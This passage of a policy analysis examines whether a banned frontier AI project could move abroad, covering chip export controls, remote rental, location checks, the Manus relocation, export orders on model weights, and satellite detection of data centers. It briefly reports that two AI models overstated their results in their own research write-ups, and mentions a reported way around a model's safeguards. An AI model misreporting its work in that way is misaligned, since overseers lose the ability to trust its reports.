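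Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim authority over about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity, but this is a rough guess because it combines two figures that measure different things. The first is the 54 percent of capacity located in the United States, which comes from a count of "hyperscale" data centers, the very large ones that big cloud and internet companies use. To this they add 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, but the 48 percent is a share of money, some of it for buildings that did not yet exist. The data also end before the UAE announced its five-gigawatt campus.

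An operator may be unable to obey a government that has legal authority over it. The host could order the operator to keep serving the project, and Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would usually have to negotiate. Some operators on their list also have little control over the computing. Equinix, for example, mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines. It could cut off a customer's electricity, but it might not know that the customer was training a forbidden model.

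A developer escaping an American ban would look for a site with a local operator. In 2024 it would have had little choice. Local operators outside China had about $40 billion of the investment, roughly the price of one gigawatt site, spread across about 78 projects. They also depended on American technology, since every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could find chip information used American designs.

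### How many chips have escaped the controls

The smuggled batches that Redwood Research describes are far too small to fill a gigawatt site. The case of Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, may be much larger. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion in equipment per gigawatt, $12 billion would equip almost half a gigawatt.

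That figure is the value of all the reported deals, not of any chips that were diverted. Suspicions about Megaspeed also vary. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the suspicion that it sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips, which it could have done without moving the chips. These allegations do not establish how many chips, if any, Megaspeed sent to China, but they have had political effects. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal.

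If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia, the arrangement may have been legal. The Bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could rent one in Malaysia. The new rule limits this exception but does not abolish it. Morrison Foerster says the Bureau now makes "contestable" claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements, so the courts may have to decide what the old rules allowed.

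Remote rental was probably a bigger weakness in the controls than smuggling for training large models. A renter gets a working site with power, cooling and fast links between the chips, whereas a smuggler's customer gets uninstalled hardware. A relocated developer could still rent chips remotely today if it were headquartered in a country not under an arms embargo. It would have to do so openly, though, because the site's owner would know who was using most of the capacity, and an informal request from US officials might be enough to make the owner refuse.

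Other chips went abroad because the government was unclear about its own rules. In May 2025, the Trump administration declined to enforce the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which had also set up worldwide chip licences. Dropping them created an opening for Chinese companies to get advanced chips through offices outside China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that older requirements still applied, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that these included the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, which applied wherever the chips were going. It is unclear how many chips had left by then, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese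 Firms*.

More chips are abroad legally than illegally, and the legal ones matter more. The five biggest American owners had 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, leaving 29 percent for everyone else. A gigawatt of recent chips would be about 6 percent of the total, so that 29 percent would fill nearly five one-gigawatt sites. Some of it belongs to other American companies, some is in China, and the rest is scattered among many owners. Even so, a wealthy host might be able to gather enough for one large training run without importing any new chips.

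### Whether Chinese chips could replace American ones

A project hosted by China could use chips from Huawei. The foreign direct product rule may cover some of these on paper, if they are made with American equipment, but American officials cannot enforce it inside China. The controls remain effective there because these chips are scarce. Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's November estimate. That figure does not measure China's share of the world's computing.

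Seven percent of Colossus 2 is still equivalent to roughly 80,000 to 105,000 H100s, depending on which of Epoch AI's November figures one uses. If Huawei's chips worked as efficiently in training as Nvidia's, which is a generous assumption, Horinger would need three or four months to do as much computing as went into Grok 4. A run ten times as large, which may be what the frontier requires in late 2026, would take about three years. Chinese chips could therefore be enough to reach a fixed level of capability, but not yet to lead. If the computing needed for a given model does fall tenfold a year, today's frontier would come within Horinger's range in late 2027.

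Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (2026) that the controls have hurt the United States. They write that the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed after more than three years of tightening restrictions. Developers such as DeepSeek are now at or near the frontier while spending much less. The restrictions may have forced China to build a cheaper and more independent industry and then give its models away. On OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to different models, Chinese open models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. They also note that when Washington allowed some H200 sales, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips, to increase demand for domestic ones.

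Their evidence is better on models than on chips. OpenRouter traffic is a small and unusual part of all AI use, and its users choose models partly on price. A popular Chinese model may also have been trained on American chips, which would make it poor evidence that China can do without them. Chip controls don't stop Chinese developers from finding better methods or learning from the outputs of American models. A narrower gap also doesn't show that the controls caused it, since the gap might have closed faster if Chinese companies could have bought all the chips they wanted. The Horinger estimate and the demand for rented American chips both suggest that computing is still scarce in China.

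Graylin and Rosenwasser take Beijing's attitude to the H200 as a sign that China is not racing to build the most capable AI at any cost. It could equally reflect a decision to accept weaker models for a few years in exchange for independence from American suppliers. On either reading, the controls give China a reason to stop relying on American chips, which would make the controls useless.

For a government trying to stop a relocated project, timing matters more than whether export controls eventually encourage a rival chip industry. Controls that do so over ten years could still delay a training run planned for next spring. But each time the United States restricts chip exports, other possible hosts have more reason to look for a second supplier, so the controls may work better on the first project that leaves than on later ones.

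### Stopping new chips and switching off old ones

Export controls are strongest before delivery, because the government needs only a few large companies to obey. After delivery, it has to find someone who can reach the machines.

| Where the chips are | What the United States can do | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet delivered | Require a licence and refuse it | Smuggling or Chinese chips |
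| Abroad, with an American operator | Order the operator to cut off the project | The host orders the operator to continue, or seizes the site |
| Abroad, with a foreign operator | Threaten the operator's and the host's future supply | The host values this training run more than later chips |
| Abroad after an illegal export | Prosecute the sellers and forbid use or repairs | Nobody knows where the chips are, or the host ignores American law |

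The government has been reluctant to interfere with chips that are already running. When it clarified the rules for Chinese companies in 2026, it let data centers keep using the chips they had received during the year of confusion, and it let suppliers keep servicing those chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that this applied to "bona fide" operators who were otherwise following the regulations. A government that feared a catastrophe might be stricter, but its order would work only if it reached someone willing to turn off the machines.

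Refusing repairs and spare parts would work slowly. A large site would gradually lose capacity as chips failed, but a 100-day training run would probably finish before this made much difference. A ban on new chips would do more to stop the project from training a second, larger model.

Location checks could help the government find out whether chips have moved. One method relies on the time that a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, and the chip answers with a code that it can produce only with a secret key stored inside it. The server measures how long the answer took. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, and this one has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

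distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in nearby Johor. An answer within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. If someone had moved the chip to Horinger, about 4,400 kilometers from Singapore, the answer would take at least 44 milliseconds. The owner could make the chip appear farther away by delaying its answer, but could not make it appear closer as long as the key stayed secret.

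Such a location check would make it harder to divert chips from a licensed site unnoticed, but it would not identify who was using them. The result for the Johor chips would be the same whether their user was a bank or a developer under an American ban, so the check would not detect remote rental. If a chip did not respond, its owner might have moved or disconnected it, or it might have a fault. For a relocated project at a known gigawatt site, the home state would already know the chips' location, which is all the check provides.

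Stopping the chip would take another feature, such as a lock that shuts it down unless it regularly receives permission to continue. The lock would give the United States direct power over a project abroad, even if the host country did not cooperate. It would also give every foreign buyer a reason to distrust American chips, because Washington could use it in an ordinary trade dispute, and a hacker who broke into the permission system might be able to shut down data centers around the world. The lock would have to be in the chips before any dispute began. Chips have a working life of three to six years, so those sold without a lock in 2026 could still be training models in 2032.

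## Whether staff, know-how and trained models can be held back

Chips are little use to a relocated project without people who know how to train a model on them. Those people can leave by plane and a trained model can be sent as a file, so a home state may find both harder to hold back than a gigawatt's worth of hardware. The closest thing to a real test is Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore in 2025. China let it leave, then intervened after an American company had bought it.

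### How Manus left China

Manus is an AI agent, a program that uses AI models to carry out multi-step tasks such as screening job applications or researching property. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, worked from Beijing and Wuhan and launched it in March 2025. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investor, soon led a $75 million investment in the company. The founders reportedly moved to Singapore in May, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*, and the headquarters followed that summer.

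Accounts differ on how many employees also moved. The earliest detailed account, *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (zhangxinyue, 2025), was published on 8 July. It reported that more than 40 core technical employees had moved, that the Chinese workforce stood at around 120, and that the company was offering severance pay to those left behind. Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, also says that 40 engineers moved and the rest lost their jobs. But *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* (Yan, 2026) says the Chinese team shrank from 120 to 40. That is probably a misreading of the original figures, since Yan later refers to the company laying off its entire Chinese team. So a little over 40 people moved, about a third of the staff if the 120 included them, or a quarter if it did not.

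The July report attributes Manus's departure from China mostly to American restrictions, and a Chinese rule on AI does not seem to have been the cause. The company could not get Nvidia's best chips, and its investors feared that a Chinese registration would make it harder to work with American models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The US Treasury was also looking into whether Benchmark's investment in Manus broke American rules on funding Chinese technology. Manus was trying to get the United States to stop treating it as a Chinese company.

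Manus also did no frontier training, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had reason from experience to build on other companies' models. TechNode's *Manus explains China exit and global shift, highlights open source agent approach* (2025) reports that Ji's previous company had developed its own models, which GPT-3 and Flan-T5 then overtook. At Manus, the team worked on what information a model receives at each step of a task and how it stores its results. A company like that needs laptops and rented computing, so it could move in a few months without finding a site, a power supply or a large stock of chips.

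### How China undid the sale

In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus, for about $2 billion. Meta said no Chinese owners would remain and Manus would close its operations in China, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Neither company notified the Chinese authorities, Yan reports. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January.

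In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned Ji and the chief executive, Xiao Hong, to Beijing. Both men were based in Singapore but went. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, though they could travel within it. The foreign ministry said it had no information about this, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026), so the evidence for the exit bans comes from the Financial Times's unnamed sources. The report is still plausible because Beijing routinely stops people it may investigate from leaving, as Fortune (2026) points out.

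On 27 April the commission prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told everyone involved to withdraw. Meta and Manus had already completed the deal, so they had to undo it. Meta barred Manus employees from its internal data systems from the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some users' data from 29 December (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). By early September it was operating under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

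China could hold the two founders because they had come to Beijing when officials asked. The sale was undone because Meta obeyed China's order, though it insisted that the purchase was legal. Meta had reasons to avoid a fight, since Chinese companies buy a lot of advertising on its platforms and the heads of its new subsidiary were stuck in China.

The April order did not require the 40 engineers to come home or the headquarters to leave Singapore. China also could not remove whatever Meta's staff had learned from Manus in the meantime. China may still regain more of the company, because Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

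China was also slow. Its order came almost four months after Meta's announcement, and the announcement of independence came more than three months after the order. If Meta had wanted Manus's engineers for a 100-day training run, it could have finished the run before the order came.

The case may have had more effect on companies that had not yet left. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that other Chinese start-ups dropped plans to move abroad to find foreign investors or partners. Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge*, describes one, MicoMind, which distanced itself from American businesses after officials warned AI founders against transferring talent. Kam thinks Beijing now considers where a company did its early research and who will control the technology, and regards engineers as part of that technology. China's 2026 rule on digital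 tokens is similar in that it applies to the people who control an issuer, wherever they incorporate it.

Yan expects the Manus case to remain unusual. It involved an American buyer and allegations that the company had moved intellectual property to Singapore without approval. Many other AI and robotics firms with Chinese links have completed foreign deals without interference. HeyGen, which generates video with AI, moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles and asked its Chinese investors to sell their shares to American investors. China seems to act when a departure becomes valuable to a rival, which leaves companies that have not yet attracted notice plenty of room to leave.

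### The American order on foreign nationals

The United States usually tries to keep know-how by restricting what a company may pass on, rather than who may leave. Its main tool is the "deemed export" rule. If a company in San Francisco gives controlled source code or technical information to an Indian engineer in the same office, American law treats this as an export to India, and the company may need a licence. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents.

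The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 applied this idea to finished AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had released the models three days before the order. It could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

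Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that the order broke with the department's earlier advice on remote access. One of the department's two legal grounds was a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The department issued the order without a review by other government departments. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

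The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, while Fable 5 remained restricted (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June it removed the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Users got both models back on 1 July, though Mythos 5 had only ever been open to selected partners.

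For two weeks, some of Anthropic's researchers could not legally use their own company's best model. It is unclear how many. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American developers were born abroad, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the engineers. That does not follow, because many people born abroad have since become American citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. The share locked out must be lower, though it could still be large enough to disrupt a company's research. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights alone might exclude some of the people needed to fix a model's safety problems.

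A deemed-export rule can only do so much to stop a project from leaving, because it limits what people can learn from then on and they keep what they already know. It might even encourage them to go. A French researcher barred from working on the company's main model has a good reason to look for a job in Paris, and France has no reason to discourage this.

### China's draft list of AI technologies

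On 16 October 2026, six months after China blocked the Manus sale, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

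Zhang notes that China's existing catalogue of export-restricted technologies includes voice recognition and personalized recommendations, and that officials investigated whether Manus's technology had left the country lawfully. But by then the company's engineers had been in Singapore for half a year. With agents on the list, a company like Manus would probably have to deal with the ministry before it moved.

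Unlike the American order, the draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The Commerce Department tried to license that kind of use in June. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licences for other open-source exports. China apparently wants foreigners to use its models while keeping the teams and methods behind them in the country.

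### How many people a project needs

Trading in Swedish shares moved without requiring any particular person to relocate. A crypto exchange needed its founders and a small technical team, who could work with ordinary servers from almost anywhere. Frontier training takes more people, and they depend more on each other. One group prepares the data, another keeps thousands of chips communicating, and another designs the tasks the model practises on. Few people in one group could do another group's job well.

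There is no reliable count of how many staff are indispensable. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model lists roughly 200 authors, which is a fair guide to the size of a capable team, though some surely contributed much more than others.

| Business | People who had to move, or would have to | What they need in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish share trading | None | A market and brokers in London |
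| Crypto exchange | The founders and a small technical team | Ordinary servers and a way to take payments |
| Manus | About 40 | Access to other companies' models |
| Frontier developer | Perhaps between several dozen and a few hundred | Each other, the company's code and a very large computing site |

The factor in the last row makes it harder for a frontier team to leave in small groups. An exchange founder who reached Singapore could be back in business within weeks. An expert in model training who arrives there alone has some valuable knowledge but cannot test it without chips, and may not know how to repair a network that a former colleague maintained. The home state could therefore badly damage the project by persuading half the team to stay. Redwood Research doubts that individuals could compete from memory alone, for much the same reason.

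Recruiting the necessary staff would still cost little compared with the site itself. If 200 people were enough, a government that could afford a $38 billion site could offer each of them $10 million and add only about 5 percent to the bill. Some would refuse any offer, especially if they agreed with their own government that the model was dangerous, but those who disagreed most with the ban would be the easiest to recruit.

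### What a state may do to stop them

If China wants to investigate someone, it can hold them without a trial and often without a public explanation. Most democracies have narrower powers. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has only signed, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may restrict this right by law where necessary for reasons such as national security. In 1981 the US Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. A government might cite that case against an engineer with dangerous knowledge, but Agee had announced a campaign against the CIA, which is not comparable to accepting a job in Abu Dhabi.

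The United States could more easily let people leave but forbid them to do the work. In October 2022 it barred Americans, wherever they lived, from supporting the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories without a licence. A similar rule for a relocated AI project would put its American staff at risk of prosecution whenever they came home. The rule would not bind foreign researchers in the same way once they had left, and a government can hardly stop another country's citizens from going home unless it charges them with a crime.

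Penalties of this kind work best on people who want something from the home state. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of Binance, lived in the UAE, which had no extradition treaty with the United States. But he flew to Seattle in 2023 to plead guilty, as part of a settlement that let his company keep operating, and later spent four months in an American prison. The founders of Manus also went to Beijing voluntarily. All three men had a business that depended on settling with the government. A team that had gone abroad to finish one forbidden model on a host government's payroll would have less to gain by returning, although its members might still have family and property at home.

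### AI systems that do part of the research

A large team is less necessary if AI systems can do more of the work. Even organizations with good access to the evidence disagree about how far this has gone.

METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, has published the strongest evidence of a change. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic was more cautious. It told investors a few days later that it had met its own threshold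 for AI-accelerated progress, but that it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), however, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior executives, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

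In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could, without guidance from researchers, invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

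These findings conflict less than they seem to. METR measured how fast a company improved when skilled staff used AI all day, while Epoch AI measured what the AI could discover alone. AI could double a good team's pace and still be a poor substitute for the team. Google DeepMind's result is harder to reconcile with the other two, but companies may differ in how they use AI and measure progress. AI can also speed up research without raising the rate of improvement if the problems are getting harder.

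For a relocated project, AI that helps good researchers would matter almost as much as AI that replaces them. The 40 or so people willing to leave might do work that used to take 80, and they would depend less on the colleagues who stayed behind. The home state would have fewer people to watch, but it would lose more with each departure. If AI could eventually invent and test training methods with little guidance, the number of willing experts might stop being a serious constraint, and a host government could run a project with its own competent engineers.

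These AI researchers need chips too, so a project short of chips would have to split its supply between its assistants and its training run. It would also need a model to act as the assistant. If it rented one from an American company over the internet, the United States could cut off its access, as the June order showed. The project would be safer from interference if it had a copy of the model's weights.

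### Copying a trained model

A set of weights is much easier to move than the people who produced it. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the developer stores each one in eight bits, or one byte. The file is then one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a playing card. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, it would take:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

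A run that the government stopped halfway can move almost as easily. Developers regularly save the state of a run to recover from hardware failures. To resume the run, the project needs the weights at higher precision and a record of recent adjustments, which together take about 14 bytes per weight with a common training method. Copying these files for the same model would take a little over three hours. The project abroad would then pay only for the rest of the training. A government that orders a run to stop should therefore secure the saved files as well as the chips.

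Companies can make it difficult for outsiders or disloyal employees to steal a trained model. They can let very few employees handle the weights, and if no customers are using the model yet, they can limit how much data leaves the machines that store it. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte file would take 100 days to copy out. These precautions do little when the company's own managers want to move the model, because the managers decide who has access and can lift the limit.

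Export law can also bind the managers, and Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both say it probably covers model weights. But an order has to come before the weights leave the country. China could make Meta return Manus and delete users' data. Outsiders could see whether Manus was independent again, but nobody can tell in the same way whether a project has deleted every copy of its weights.

A developer could also publish the weights, which would let anyone download them, including a team in another country. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of a model once it is published. American export law generally exempts widely available software, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that open models have so far avoided export restrictions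 because nobody could contain them after release. China's draft has a similar exemption. So in both countries publication may be the simplest way to take a model beyond the reach of export law, unless the government forbids it first.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think American controls encourage this. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published one a day later. They regard both releases as responses to the order, but Z.ai and Rio must have finished training before they heard of it, so the order affected at most the timing and advertising. Stronger evidence for their argument is that countries such as Singapore and the UAE have built national models on Qwen, a family of open Chinese models that Washington cannot withdraw.

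Outsiders can also learn from a model whose weights remain secret. In distillation, they send it a very large number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of distilling its models. The home state can make distillation harder by keeping the model off the market, and a ban on an unreleased model would already do that.

Published weights give a relocated project much less than a frontier laboratory has. The project can adapt the model and use it as a research assistant, but it doesn't get the training data or the developer's code. If the government feared the next model, it could still try to stop the training run. Controlling the engineers would no longer help against a model already published, and the government could only try to limit who had enough chips to run many copies at once.

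## Whether power use gives a relocated project away

Engineers and model weights can leave a country unnoticed, but a large number of working chips is hard to hide. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a site that uses hundreds of megawatts has to release that heat outdoors, through equipment that satellites can photograph. Researchers already find and measure many such sites with commercial satellite images. A home state could find a relocated gigawatt project in the same way, though the host might announce it first. Finding the project might not help the home state stop it.

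### How outsiders find and measure a data center

Researchers at Epoch AI usually learn of a data center from news reports, company announcements or social media, then look for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images, found a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while mapping a Meta site nearby.

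From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI distinguishes the two by looking for three things together:

- Cooling units, which are large boxes with fans on top, standing around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, which usually burn diesel and stand in rows along the walls.
- A substation, where power arrives from the grid. In China this is often inside a building of its own, with cables coming out.

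Permits provide some details that images don't show. American companies need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number and size of the generators and may include blueprints and the owner's name. Backup generators can often run the whole site, so their total capacity is a rough guide to its power use. However, the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than they would need to run the whole site.

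Cooling equipment is usually the best clue to how much power a site uses. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how their capacity depends on features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of the fans. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate that the towers can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat.

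A permit for the building provides a check. It says that 144,480 gallons of water a minute can flow through the towers. By an industry rule of thumb, every 3 gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but they describe the cooling capacity of one building, and the computers inside may use less power than that. Epoch AI estimates IT power by dividing cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Its *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 megawatts of IT power.

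Other evidence can show whether a site is running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image that the British company SatVu took of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image was detailed enough to distinguish working chillers and transformers from idle ones. The satellite that took it failed in 2023, and SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026. Sometimes an ordinary satellite photograph is enough. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged in its *Satellite Explorer* that a building at Huawei's Horinger site was operating, partly because some of its cooling fans had left colored smears in the image. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so moving objects blur like this.

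Power generation can also leave traces in the air. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 gets electricity from gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, which emit nitrogen oxides. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, measured this pollution with a NASA satellite instrument. They averaged its readings over two-week periods, subtracted the pattern from before the turbines arrived, and corrected the result using seven power plants whose emissions were already known. They first detected the Mississippi plant's emissions in December 2025. After February 2026, the plant emitted an average of about 870 kilograms an hour, roughly 19 times what they expected from the permit for the site's permanent turbines.

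At the expected level, the satellite would have detected nothing. The method worked because most of the turbines were temporary units without equipment to clean their exhaust. A relocated project with cleaner turbines or grid power would not show up in this way. Gauld and colleagues also knew where to look, so they could compare the air before and after.

### How accurate the estimates are and what they miss

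Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power capacity are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, about 80 percent of the time. If it estimates 1,000 megawatts, the true capacity is probably between about 710 and 1,400 megawatts. That is accurate enough to tell a frontier training site from an ordinary data center. The cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the figures available for comparison, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of those figures, so it may be less accurate for other sites.

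The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was far too much for its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon buildings cause a different problem, because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

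On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 30 and 79 percent. Coverage was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The rise shows how much a small organization can find in a year using mostly public information.

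Epoch AI has not looked for much of the other 54 percent, so the gap does not show that this computing is hidden. Epoch AI started with the United States and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. The missing computing also leaves other records. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used Epoch AI's ownership data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. They think further work could identify most of the other owners, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for about one gigawatt site if they were all in the same place, which is unlikely.

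Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can detect most sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to disguise them, but that detection is much less reliable below that size. The threshold comes from one small study, in which a computer program that sorted satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to set the threshold precisely, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than independent researchers can.

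Even large sites are difficult to find without a tip. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that satellite photographs are good for following construction at a known location but poor for finding a data center from scratch, because the buildings can look too ordinary. A relocated project might also be in a country that publishes no permits, so researchers would lose one of their best sources.

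Analysts may know a lot about a building without knowing who is using it. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative". Cloud companies often keep their contracts with AI developers secret, and cooling towers look the same whoever rents the chips. For a government enforcing a ban on one developer, not knowing the user is a more serious problem than a 40 percent error in the power estimate.

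### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for moving large amounts of computing to escape a ban. Miners run specialized machines that make trillions of guesses a second at a number, and a correct guess earns new bitcoins. A country's share of the world's mining is its share of these guesses. In 2021, China banned mining as well as trading, and its share changed greatly.

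| Date | China's share of world Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | Near zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

The figures up to January 2022 come from the University of Cambridge. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) explains that four mining pools told the Cambridge researchers where their members' internet connections appeared to be. These pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the earnings, covered about 37 percent of world mining. The 2025 figure is not strictly comparable because it comes from Hashrate Index, which Reuters cited in a report carried by GulfBase (2025). Another firm, CryptoQuant, put the share at 15 to 20 percent.

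China's share had already fallen by nearly 30 percentage points before the crackdown in June 2021, so the ban did not cause the whole decline. The share of zero reported that summer is more puzzling. Miners can hide their location by routing their connection through another country, and the ban gave them a strong reason to do so.

The best evidence that many miners shut down is a fall in the total number of guesses. Anyone can estimate this total from how quickly the network finds correct guesses, without knowing where the machines are. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that it fell by 38 percent in June 2021. Miners hiding their locations could not have caused that, because their machines would still have counted toward the total. The fall was a little smaller than China's share in April, so either some Chinese miners carried on or miners elsewhere added machines in the same weeks.

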